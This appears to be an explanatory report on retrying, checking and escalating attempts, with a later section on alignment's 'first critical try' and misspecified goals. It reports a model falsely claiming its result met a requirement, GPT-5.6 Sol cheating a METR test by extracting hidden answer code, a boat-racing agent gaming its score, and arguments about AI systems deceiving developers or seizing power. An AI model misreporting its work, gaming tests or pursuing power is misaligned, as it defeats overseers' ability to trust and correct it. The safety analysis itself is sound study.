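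Iyengar later reports that a check's false-positive rate is higher for stronger models, from 1.5 per cent for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o on one of the sets that Stroebl and colleagues used. This result and that of Stroebl and colleagues can both be true, because Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and 31 per cent of its errors pass, while a weak one is right 10 per cent of the time and 1.5 per cent of its errors pass. A program that passes is then right with probability 0.97 if it comes from the strong model and 0.88 if it comes from the weak one, because the strong model makes far fewer errors, even though a larger share of them pass.

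An agent that measures its check's error rates on quick work therefore cannot assume the same rates for careful work. For checks that give a score, adjusting the pass mark may solve the problem. With the same fixed pass mark for two models, 16 of 19 scoring programs let through more wrong answers from the stronger model than from the weaker one. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each model, so that 90 per cent of that model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so.

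### Majority voting

If an agent can't check its answers, it can compare its attempts and submit the most common answer. This works if correct attempts give the same answer and wrong ones give different answers.

In the running example, each attempt is right with probability 0.35, and the effect of voting depends on how often wrong attempts agree. If the question has only two possible answers, all wrong attempts agree, and since they outnumber the correct ones on average, voting lowers accuracy. Six votes, with ties broken at random, then give the right answer with probability 0.24. If the question has so many possible answers that no two wrong attempts ever agree, two correct attempts are enough to win the vote, and six votes give the right answer with probability 0.72.

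As the number of votes grows, the result settles on the answer the agent is most likely to produce. Using many votes therefore helps on a task only if the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer. This requires an accuracy above 0.50 when there are two possible answers, but a much lower accuracy may be enough when there are more.

More votes can first raise and then lower average accuracy, because some tasks meet the condition and others don't. For example, if an agent's accuracy on two-choice questions is 85 per cent for half of them and 40 per cent for the rest, a single attempt is right 62.5 per cent of the time. Three votes raise this to 64.6 per cent, but with nine it drops to 63.0. With very many votes it approaches 50 per cent, because the agent is then almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second.

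Voting also leaves many correct answers unused. Iyengar reports that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems in an average attempt. Majority voting raised this to about 43 per cent, where it levelled off. Yet with enough attempts the model produced at least one correct answer to 98 per cent of the problems, so on more than half of them it found the right answer but gave some wrong answer more often. Voting also requires answers that the agent can compare, and two correct programs or two good essays will rarely be identical.

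Agents can also take a vote among checks. If a result had to pass two independent checks, each letting through 10 per cent of errors, only 1 per cent of errors would pass both, and the ceiling in the running example would rise from 0.84 to 0.98. But checks can share errors just as attempts can. Iyengar used the recorded verdicts of eight language models acting as judges on 500 mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2 per cent and that of correct answers by only 2.6 per cent, so τ/f fell and the extra verdicts were useless or slightly harmful. The judges' errors overlapped less on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 per cent more correct ones. With 64 candidate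 answers, it added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate.

It is hard to predict how much repeated checking will improve reliability. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) compares two simulated checks. One passes a tenth of the errors every time, which limits reliability to 0.91 however often the agent repeats the check. The other passes the same tenth 97 per cent of the time, so enough repetitions would catch them all. The two checks were nearly indistinguishable with five verdicts on each result, but clearly different with 50. The difference would hardly matter to most agents, since the second check would need about 150 repetitions to catch 99 per cent of that tenth.

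### Abandoning an attempt early

An agent that checks for success only at the end of an attempt has already spent the time. Sometimes signs of failure appear earlier, and the agent can stop and start again. The restart rules in an earlier section depended only on elapsed time, whereas here the agent also uses what it observes.

Suppose that four minutes into each ten-minute quick attempt the agent looks for a warning sign, which appears in 70 per cent of the attempts that would fail and 10 per cent of those that would succeed. If the agent abandons every attempt with the sign, the average attempt takes 7.06 minutes instead of 10. The chance of success per attempt also drops, from 0.35 to 0.315, because the agent cuts some successes short. As with restarts, dividing the average time per attempt by its chance of success gives the average time to a success:

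7.06/0.315 = 22.4 minutes

Without the warning sign it was 28.6 minutes, so the agent saves about a fifth of the time. The agent would save nothing if the sign appeared in more than about 35 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded.

There is a simple rule for a single attempt. The agent should abandon it if

chance that it will still succeed < time left in the attempt ÷ average time to a success from a fresh start

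In the example, an attempt with the warning sign has 6 minutes left, and a fresh start takes 22.4 minutes on average, so the threshold is 0.27. The attempt's chance of succeeding is only 0.07, so the agent should stop. Under the same rule, the method helps little when nearly every attempt succeeds, because the chance of success may still be high even after a warning.

*Optimal decision making in robotic assembly and other trial-and-error tasks* (Watson and Correll, 2023) tested early abandonment on a robot arm that pushes a metal bearing into a tightly fitting hole. The robot can easily detect at the end whether the bearing is in place, but during the attempt it has only noisy readings of force and torque. Watson and Correll recorded 250 attempts, adding small random errors to the starting position so that enough would fail, and trained a neural network to predict the outcome. The network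 began making predictions seven seconds after contact. When it was at least 90 per cent confident of failure, the robot stopped and started again.

In 120 trials without abandonment, about half of the attempts failed and the robot needed 101.6 seconds on average to insert a bearing. In another 120 trials with abandonment, it needed 83.4 seconds, about 18 per cent less. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, 101 and 81 seconds.) An average attempt without abandonment lasted about 51 seconds, and the network took about 36 seconds to predict a failure, so stopping a failing attempt saved only the rest of it. The robot also had to repeat every good insertion that the network wrongly stopped. Watson and Correll call these errors false negatives. They are the only prediction errors that can make abandonment slower than letting every attempt finish, because a failure that the network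 misses takes the same time as it would without abandonment.

The size of the saving is uncertain. Times varied so much from trial to trial that the difference between the two averages is only about 1.6 standard errors. Watson and Correll's much stronger result (p = 0.0002) excludes all trials in which the first attempt succeeded. Wrongly abandoning a first attempt turns one of those short trials into a longer one, so the comparison leaves out part of the time lost to false alarms.

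Their formula for the average time uses the same reasoning as the one above, and its predictions came within 3 per cent of the measurements. As printed, its count of attempts that lead to a retry omits failures that the network never classified, so they need to be added. The formula holds only if predictions arrive, on average, before attempts end by themselves, and if the robot can always start again. In more than 200 attempts, no bearing jammed.

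### Escalation

Escalation means starting with a quick attempt and moving to a more careful one only after a failure. In the running example, an agent that makes a ten-minute attempt and, if it fails, a full careful one needs up to 70 minutes. But it needs only 49 on average, because 35 per cent of the time it stops after ten, and it succeeds with probability 0.935. That is both faster and more reliable than a careful attempt alone. If the careful attempt takes C minutes and the quick one c, starting with the quick one saves time on average whenever

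accuracy of the quick attempt > c/C

Here c/C is 10/60, or 0.17, and the quick attempt's accuracy is 0.35.

If the limit is strictly 60 minutes, the careful attempt can take only 50. On the curve we fitted to the running example earlier, its accuracy is then about 0.86, and the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.91, slightly below the 0.925 for six independent quick attempts. But if the quick method has the shared fault from the previous section and the careful method does not, the probability for six quick attempts falls to 0.815, while escalation, which changes the method as well as spending more time, stays at 0.91.

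How well escalation works depends heavily on the accuracy of the check. If the check passes 10 per cent of wrong results, the agent sometimes accepts a bad quick result and never makes the careful attempt. With the full 70 minutes available, its chance of handing in a correct result is 0.35 + 0.585 × 0.90 = 0.88, below the 0.90 of the careful attempt alone.

Sellers of language models now offer a similar choice through a setting that controls how much a model reasons before and between its actions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares these effort settings for eight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, computer terminal tasks and repairs to large software projects. The paper's escalation policy starts at the lowest effort and, if an external check finds a failure, makes one fresh attempt at the highest.

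On the terminal tasks, the figures for three of the models were:

| Model | Success at highest effort only | Success with escalation | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

The costs include both attempts whenever the model needed two. All eight models solved more of the terminal tasks with escalation, but it raised costs for four of them, including an 88 per cent increase for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the other three sets, the median saving across models was 25.3 per cent for mathematics, 41.5 per cent for science questions and 15.5 per cent for software repairs. The repair figure comes from a corrected version of the tasks, in which models could not look up existing answers. Sun and colleagues also priced users' waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, which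 raised the saving for GPT-5.6-sol on the terminal tasks from 17.4 to 26.3 per cent.

The cost figures are more informative than the success figures. Sun and colleagues reconstructed the policy from separate runs at each setting instead of running it directly. They counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run solved it, so escalation cannot score lower than the highest effort alone. Part of its advantage comes from getting a second try, and on the terminal tasks the gain for GPT-5.6-sol is about five tasks.

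A fairer comparison gives every policy two attempts. Sun and colleagues did this using published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Five of their models had four runs at each setting. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task, which includes a second attempt only if the first failed.

| Model | Two low-effort attempts | Low, then high | Two high-effort attempts |
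|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Escalation was better than two low-effort attempts for every model, and two high-effort attempts solved the most tasks. Whether the last few percentage points are worth the money depends on the model. Replacing the low-effort first attempt with a high-effort one costs about $73 more per additional task solved for GPT-5.6-sol, and about 87 cents more for GPT-5.6-luna. A low-effort attempt with GPT-5.6-luna costs roughly 5 per cent as much as a high-effort one but succeeds less than 3 per cent of the time, so by the rule above it doesn't pay for itself.

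Outside DeepSWE, the evidence on the long tasks is weaker. Sun and colleagues ran each terminal and repair task only once at each setting, and used 44 repair tasks, so chance could explain many of the differences between settings on particular tasks. The policy also needs a reliable external check, which many users don't have, and a model's own checking is a poor substitute. In one terminal task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the external check showed that it didn't, and the low-effort run passed. The models also couldn't reliably choose the right effort beforehand. When they picked a setting from the task description alone, they didn't consistently do better than random choice.

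### Learning from a failed attempt

The retries in Sun and colleagues' study are blind, so the second attempt starts afresh and uses only the fact that the first failed. Knowing this can help, since a failure may point to a hard task or a shared fault, but the benefit can be small. Iyengar simulated a policy that updated its estimates after each rejection and switched between models accordingly. It solved only 0.19 percentage points more programming tasks than a policy with a fixed mix of models, a difference well within what chance could produce.

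An informed retry also uses what happened during the failed attempt, such as an error message or where a part got stuck. *Interpreting Contact Interactions to Overcome Failure in Robot Assembly Tasks* (2021) compares retries with and without this information, using a robot that fits pegs into holes without knowing exactly where the holes are or which peg each one takes. A person stepped in if the robot had not placed a peg after 30 steps. When the robot used only the fact that an attempt had failed, which helped it rule out types of hole, it needed help with 26.4 per cent of 500 pegs. When it also used what it had felt during the attempt to correct its estimate of the hole's position, it needed help with 1.0 per cent. A third version, which also used the same sensor data to identify the type of hole, needed help with 2.2 per cent. The difference between the last two is only six pegs and may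 be chance, but both differ from the first by far too much for chance to be a likely explanation.

Learning can justify a cheap first attempt that will probably fail. Suppose the agent spends the first 10 of its 60 minutes on a quick attempt with accuracy p, and the remaining 50 on a careful one whose accuracy after the failure is q. This is better than a single 60-minute attempt with accuracy 0.90 if

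p + (1 − p)q > 0.90

With p = 0.35, q has to exceed 0.846. The shortened careful attempt already has an accuracy of 0.86, so the agent doesn't need to learn anything from a failed quick attempt. With p = 0.05, q has to exceed 0.895, and with no chance of immediate success it has to exceed 0.90. In that last case, the agent must learn enough from the failed attempt to cut the careful attempt's chance of failure by more than a quarter, from about 0.137 to below 0.10. Ten minutes of trying may well be enough for that on an unfamiliar task, but probably not on one the agent has done many times.

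The gain is largest when the careful attempt might go in entirely the wrong direction. Suppose a question has two equally plausible readings, and a careful answer is right with probability 0.90 under the correct reading and useless under the other. An agent that picks a reading and works for the full hour succeeds with probability 0.45. Suppose instead that it starts with a rough ten-minute attempt, which can never succeed but identifies the correct reading nine times out of ten. The careful attempt that follows is shorter, so its chance of being right under the correct reading falls to 0.86, but the agent's overall chance of success rises to 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77.

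A failure is useful in this way only if different failures would lead the agent to do different things next. If it would make the same careful attempt however the first ten minutes went, the quick attempt is worth only its own chance of success. For the same reason, an agent that wants to learn from a quick attempt should start with the part of the task it is least sure about, even if that makes the attempt more likely to fail.

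## When a failed attempt does lasting harm

So far, the agent could try again after every failure. Some failures make that impossible, as when one too many wrong passcodes erases a phone. Suppose that a quick attempt in the running example still succeeds with probability 0.35 but now has a 0.05 probability of disaster, meaning that the agent cannot continue with this task or any other. With the remaining probability of 0.60, the attempt fails harmlessly and the agent can try again.

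Six quick attempts then produce a success with probability 0.834. Without disasters the figure was 0.925, and the careful attempt's is 0.90. If d is the chance of disaster per attempt, then

chance of success within n attempts = p/(p + d) × (1 − (1 − p − d)^n)

This is the formula for an imperfect check, with disasters in place of wrongly accepted results, since either ends the series. The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that the series has ended within n attempts.

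| Quick attempts allowed | Success | Disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.080 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.686 | 0.098 | 0.216 |
| 6 | 0.834 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| 12 | 0.873 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| Unlimited | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 |

### The ratio of success to disaster

With unlimited attempts, the chance of a success before a disaster is p/(p + d), which depends only on the ratio of p to d. Here the ratio is 7, so the chance is 0.875. Making more than six attempts adds at most four percentage points to the chance of success. Doubling p or halving d would raise the chance with unlimited attempts to 0.933.

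A much smaller risk is enough to reverse the original result. If the careful attempt still succeeds with probability 0.90, it beats six quick ones whenever d is above about 0.013. An agent would have trouble showing that its own risk is lower than that, because even if d were 0.013, about one agent in twenty would get through 230 attempts without a disaster. Records also tend to make risky methods look safer than they are, because the agents that had disasters are no longer there to report them.

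A disaster may also be worse than simply failing at the task. If a disaster loses K times as much as a success gains, another attempt is worth making only when p is greater than d × K, so in the example K has to be below 7. As with an imperfect check, if the first attempt is worth making, so is another.

That changes with the shared fault from the earlier section. Each failure then lowers the next attempt's chance of success, but the chance of disaster stays at 0.05 per attempt. An agent that would lose four times as much from a disaster as it would gain from a success should stop after four failures.

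When every attempt is scored, p/d is the average number of successes before the first disaster. Quick attempts average 7 successes, and the first disaster comes on average at the twentieth attempt, after a little more than three hours. If the careful method had a 0.01 chance of disaster, it would average 90 successes before the first one, but it would produce them more slowly. Over five hours, quick attempts would still produce more successes, 5.5 against 4.4. The careful method would overtake them after about seven hours, so an agent that expects to go on working has more reason to be careful than one that is about to stop.

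### When every step must succeed

If every step of a task must succeed, a single failure that the agent can't repair makes the whole task fail. With a hundred independent steps that each have a 0.99 probability of success, the probability that they all succeed is only about 0.37.

| Steps | 0.99 each | 0.999 each | 0.9999 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
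| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.905 |

When failures are rare, the chance of completing a task without one depends almost entirely on the number of steps multiplied by the failure rate of each. If a task has ten times as many steps, each must fail a tenth as often to keep that chance the same.

Repetition can still help if the agent repeats individual steps. Suppose each of the hundred steps succeeds with probability 0.99, and the agent notices a failure at once and can retry that step once. Both tries fail only once in 10,000 times, so all hundred steps succeed with probability 0.99. The retries add about one step on average. Two complete runs would take up to twice as long and would have only a 0.60 probability of at least one success.

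Retries don't help with failures that the agent can't undo. If one failure in ten does permanent damage, each step has a 0.001 chance of causing it, and the chance of finishing falls from 0.99 to 0.90 even with retries. It therefore makes sense to find the few irreversible steps, such as deleting the original file or sending the letter, and to take extra care with them.

### Task length at 50 and 80 per cent success

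Tests of AI systems show how much shorter tasks must be for a system to succeed more often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a given probability. Task length here means the time a human expert takes, not the AI system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers run a system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fit a curve of success against human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

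METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success and about 3 hours at 80 per cent. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore cut the task length to about a fifth or less. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, which have a similar ratio: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent.

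If a long task were a chain of equally risky steps, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 5 hours. The measured 80 per cent horizon is shorter, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. When GPT-5 attempted tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so retries could help only with the rest.

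METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through the 16-hour and 3-hour horizons to 99 per cent gives about 4 minutes. This estimate is very unreliable, but it illustrates why a horizon of two working days does not mean people can leave the system alone for two days.

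The measurements have other limits. METR considers any value above 16 hours measured with the same set of tasks unreliable. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs are messier. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, meaning runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

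METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't state the success rate, so we can't compare this length with the 3-hour figure. He adds that no model met the standard on work that calls for judgement.

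The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures greatly overstate what the systems do in practice, citing data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. The tasks that AI completed there with 80 per cent success were far shorter than projections from METR's data imply, and at OpenAI they lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, and an agent can most easily notice and repair a failure on those tasks.

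### Choices made once

An agent can often rely on averages when it faces a risk many times, but not when it faces the risk only once. How much this difference should matter has been in dispute since 1963, when the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered a colleague. The colleague refused an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets (Wulff, Hills and Hertwig, 2012, *Adaptive Information Search and Decision Making over Single and Repeated Plays*).

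Samuelson considered the colleague's preference irrational, even though a hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and the chance of an overall loss is less than one in 2,000. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however much money he had. After 99 bets he would want to refuse the last one, so a series of 100 is worse for him than a series of 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to one, which he has already refused.

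The argument assumes that the colleague would refuse the single bet "however much money he had". Someone for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same would refuse it only if he owned less than $200. The colleague would have needed far more than that to cover the worst outcome of a hundred bets, a loss of $10,000. A richer person with these preferences should accept both the single bet and the series. Wulff and colleagues report that after fifty years of debate the prevailing view is that the colleague was not irrational. Some theorists have shown that he could be maximising expected utility over the total outcome of the series. Others think that people care separately about their chance of coming out ahead, which is much higher after a hundred bets than after one.

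Repetition protects the colleague only if he can keep betting. Suppose he has to stop when his money runs out but can otherwise bet for as long as he likes. If he starts with $100, he will eventually go broke with probability 0.62, even though every bet is in his favour. With $300 the probability is 0.24, and with $1,000 it is less than 0.01. Most of the risk comes in the first few bets, before he has built up a reserve.

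To compare single and repeated play, Wulff and colleagues asked people to choose between a fairly safe option and a risky one that paid more on average, such as 3 points for certain or a 5 per cent chance of 92. Participants could first sample both options as often as they liked. One group was paid 100 times the result of a single draw, and another was paid the total of 100 draws. Each option's average payment was the same in both groups, but the second group chose the risky option more often and took more samples before deciding.

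In this example, the risky option beats the safe one 5 per cent of the time in a single draw and 74 per cent of the time over a hundred draws, so anyone who wants to come out ahead has good reason to choose the safe option for one draw and the risky one for a hundred. The analysis left out 42 of the 124 participants, mostly because their answers looked unsystematic, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Wulff and colleagues compare people facing a single draw with a bird that must eat regularly to survive and may starve before it benefits from a better long-run average.

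### Waiting for a better chance

An agent with only one attempt can sometimes choose when to make it. In basketball, a team must shoot before the shot clock runs out, but a player with a mediocre chance can wait for a better one. Skinner (2011), in *The problem of shot selection in basketball*, worked out how good a chance has to be to be worth taking. He defines the quality of a chance as the average number of points it will produce. Suppose this is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on earlier chances.

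The team should shoot if the present chance is better than the average result of waiting. On the last chance it should accept anything, which gives 0.5 points on average. With one more chance to come, it should therefore shoot only if the present one is better than 0.5. Half the chances are, and they average 0.75, while the other half lead to the last chance and its average of 0.5. The whole is worth 0.625, which becomes the requirement when two chances remain. In general, if f(n) is the required quality with n chances still to come,

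f(n + 1) = (1 + f(n)²)/2

The requirement falls as time runs out. It is lower at every stage if the team might lose the ball while it waits (a turnover). The last column assumes a 10 per cent chance of a turnover between one opportunity and the next.

| Chances still to come | Required quality | Required quality with turnovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
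| 4 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.63 |

The disaster here is a turnover. If turnovers were impossible, a team with unlimited time could wait for a perfect shot. Because they can happen, a possession is worth only 0.63 points even with unlimited time, and the team should take any shot worth more than that. In this case the risk of disaster comes from waiting, so it is a reason to act sooner.

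In the published version, Skinner (2012) compared the model with records from 4,720 professional games. Teams shot less often early in the shot clock than is optimal under the model, and the best strategy would have won them more than ten extra games in an 82-game season. Players may expect better chances than they will get. They may also forget that they could lose the ball, which would explain why the model fitted the early-clock data better when it left out turnovers. But teams also seem to create more chances as the clock runs down, which would make waiting more reasonable. In addition, no one records the quality of the shots that players decline. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) also notes that the quality of chances probably changes with the time left.

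### NASA's cheap missions

NASA has tried both careful missions and cheap ones. In 1992 its new head, Daniel Goldin, began to replace large missions with many small ones under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", and he accepted that more of them would fail. The following year NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million mission of the older kind, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Mars Global Surveyor, a product of the new approach, carried most of the same instruments for far less money and worked at Mars for nine years.

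Howard McCurdy, who wrote a history of the approach, counted 16 missions, ten of which succeeded. One of the successes, Mars Pathfinder, landed a small rover in 1997. Four of the six failures came in 1999. In March, the space telescope WIRE lost its coolant soon after launch because its cover came off too early. In September, Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low over the planet because ground software gave the effect of its thrusters in imperial units and the navigators read the figures as metric. In December, Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent, along with Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes travelling with it. Investigators thought the lander's software had probably registered the jolt of its unfolding legs as touchdown and switched off the engines too soon.

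Three of these failures shared a cause. The orbiter and the lander belonged to one project, which an independent review judged underfunded by at least 30 per cent, and Deep Space 2 depended on the lander to reach Mars. The 1999 failures are therefore weaker evidence against cheap missions in general than four unrelated failures would be.

Dan Ward, a US Air Force officer, later defended the record. He argued that NASA should have counted successes per dollar instead of successes per launch, since all 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, a single large mission to Saturn. This is the right kind of measure when every mission is scored and a failure loses only its own cost, and by it NASA got ten successes for less than the price of one. But it treats all successes as equal. Cassini studied Saturn for 13 years, and none of the small missions could have done that work, so more successes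 for the money may or may not mean more science.

There is also evidence that NASA cut too far. Analysts at the Aerospace Corporation found that failures were concentrated among missions that had little time and money for their complexity. If so, slightly fewer missions with more testing might have beaten both approaches, as four medium attempts beat six quick ones on the curve fitted to the running example. The failures also affected later missions, as NASA cancelled the lander it had planned for 2001 and put more money and supervision into the Mars missions that followed. Because NASA depends on public support, each failure carries a small risk to the whole programme.

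### Erring in either direction

Goldin's tolerance of failure fits a principle that Owen Cotton-Barratt set out in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. When a decision lies on a spectrum, an agent should choose a point that could turn out to be too far in either direction. Someone who leaves early enough to be sure of catching a train, for example, is probably leaving too early.

His argument assumes that the value of a decision rises smoothly to a peak and then falls. Suppose the agent has a best guess of where the peak is, but the peak could well be higher up the scale and is unlikely to be lower. Moving up a little from that guess is a clear gain if the peak is higher, and loses very little if the guess was exactly right, because the curve is almost flat near its top. The agent should keep moving up until the expected gain from going further equals the expected loss, and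 by then it may have gone too far.

In Cotton-Barratt's example, missing a train is as bad as waiting 100 minutes. A traveller who leaves a margin of 5 minutes misses 5 per cent of trains, and margins of 6, 7 and 8 minutes reduce this to 3, 2 and 1.5 per cent. An extra minute is worth adding if it lowers the chance of missing the train by more than one percentage point, so the best margin is 6 or 7 minutes, and a sensible traveller will sometimes miss a train. The same reasoning, applied to past decisions, leads to the advice that people who have never missed a flight are spending too much time in airports.

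The advice becomes dangerous when one of the two errors is irreversible. Cotton-Barratt warns against making the two errors equally likely without considering how much each one loses. His example is taking an early train to a job interview. If missing the train were as bad as waiting 10,000 minutes, the best margin in his table would be the longest one, 15 minutes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of missing it. That traveller would probably make several hundred trips without missing a train, and that record would not show that the margin was too long. The value of the outcome may also drop suddenly on one side of the best choice instead of declining gradually, and then a slight error on that side loses everything.

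Where the agent can still adjust its margin, a weaker form of the principle applies. Most of its errors should be on the safe side, and it should expect to waste some time. If it waits to see both kinds of error before deciding that the balance is right, it will learn about the irreversible kind too late.

### The first critical try

Some researchers think building very capable AI systems presents this problem. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first try whose failure would prevent another. A system with the wrong goals that is much more capable than people could kill them or stop them from correcting it.

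People can therefore experiment safely only on systems too weak to do this. According to the argument, these systems differ from the dangerous ones in the most important way, because a system that reasons well might behave as its developers wish until it is strong enough to gain from doing otherwise. Similarly, a person who handles ten dollars honestly may not be honest with a billion, because stealing ten dollars was never worth the risk.

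Supporters of the argument point to spacecraft, which engineers also can't fully test in advance. NASA lost Mars Observer even though it understood the physics and had flown similar missions. Fuel and oxidiser vapour most likely leaked past a valve during the spacecraft's 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground had reproduced this. A means of repair can fail too. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander a software update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates.

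Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave one of the best-known replies in 2022. He expected people to learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and from failures that do limited harm. Others added that AI systems will probably try to deceive people before they can do it well, so developers should catch early attempts and study them. Some alignment failures also do only ordinary damage, as when a system exploits errors in how its work is scored. A system that secretly seeks power might do permanent damage, so the risk of lasting harm depends largely on how often failures take that form. A first attempt to seize power could also fail and serve as a warning, although it might not prevent a later one.

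Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether lessons from earlier systems are enough to prevent a fatal failure in a later one. He doesn't claim that earlier systems teach nothing, and most of his critics accept that some failures would be final. Suppose that a method of alignment has a 0.40 chance of containing a fault that would be fatal in a very capable system. If tests on weaker systems can expose three-quarters of such faults, and developers repair all they find, the chance falls to 0.10. If tests can expose only a quarter, it falls to 0.30, and more tests of the same kind won't lower it further. Nobody knows what share of these faults tests can expose. Developers can get some evidence by checking whether repairs that worked on one generation of systems still work on the next, but that evidence also comes only from systems that people have survived.

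One success may not be enough either. If developers keep building more capable systems, each could be another critical try, and all of them would have to succeed. If each of twenty tries has a 0.99 chance of success, the chance that all twenty succeed is about 0.82. The total risk stays bounded only if the risk from each new system falls quickly, for example because the first aligned systems help make later ones safe.

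The reply also holds only if developers have time to notice a failure, understand it and repair the cause before the next system arrives. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report that estimated AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very many people or overthrow the government within six months. Mother Jones calls that timeline an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks.

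According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano also wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. This is compatible with his earlier reply, because a pause would give people more time to learn from failures they can survive. But the pause would lower the chance of disaster on the critical try only if those failures resemble the catastrophic one.

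## When the goal is misspecified

So far, every chance of success in this report has been the chance of meeting the stated goal. A goal is misspecified when it differs from what the person who set it wanted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It maximised its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

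A misspecified goal can reverse the advice of the earlier sections, whether they favored one careful attempt or many quick ones. Careful attempts may miss the intended result more consistently than sloppy ones, while many attempts give the agent more chances to find a result that meets the stated goal but not the intended one.

### When accuracy hurts

Suppose each attempt lands somewhere on a line. The agent aims at the stated target, but the intended target is one unit away. An attempt is a hit only if it lands within 0.2 units of the intended target. Attempts follow a normal distribution around the stated target, with a smaller standard deviation for careful work than for quick work.

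| Spread | Chance of a hit if the stated target is right | Chance of a hit if it is one unit off | At least one hit in ten if it is one unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.683 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.047 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.097 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.27 |

The smallest spread is best when the agent aims at the right target, but a larger spread can be better when the target is wrong. In that case, ten attempts with a spread of 1 produce at least one hit nearly two-thirds of the time, while an agent with a spread of 0.2 would need about 22,000 attempts for an even chance of a hit.

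The best spread has a simple formula when the tolerance is small. Let b be the distance between the two targets, δ the tolerance and σ the spread. The chance of a hit is then roughly the width of the acceptable zone, 2δ, times the height of the normal curve at distance b:

chance of a hit ≈ 2δ/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−b²/(2σ²))

The logarithm of this expression changes with σ at the rate −1/σ + b²/σ³, which is zero when σ = b, so the best spread equals the offset. With a tolerance of 0.2, the exact best spread is 0.993. It is the same for any number of attempts, because raising the chance that each attempt hits also raises the chance that at least one does.

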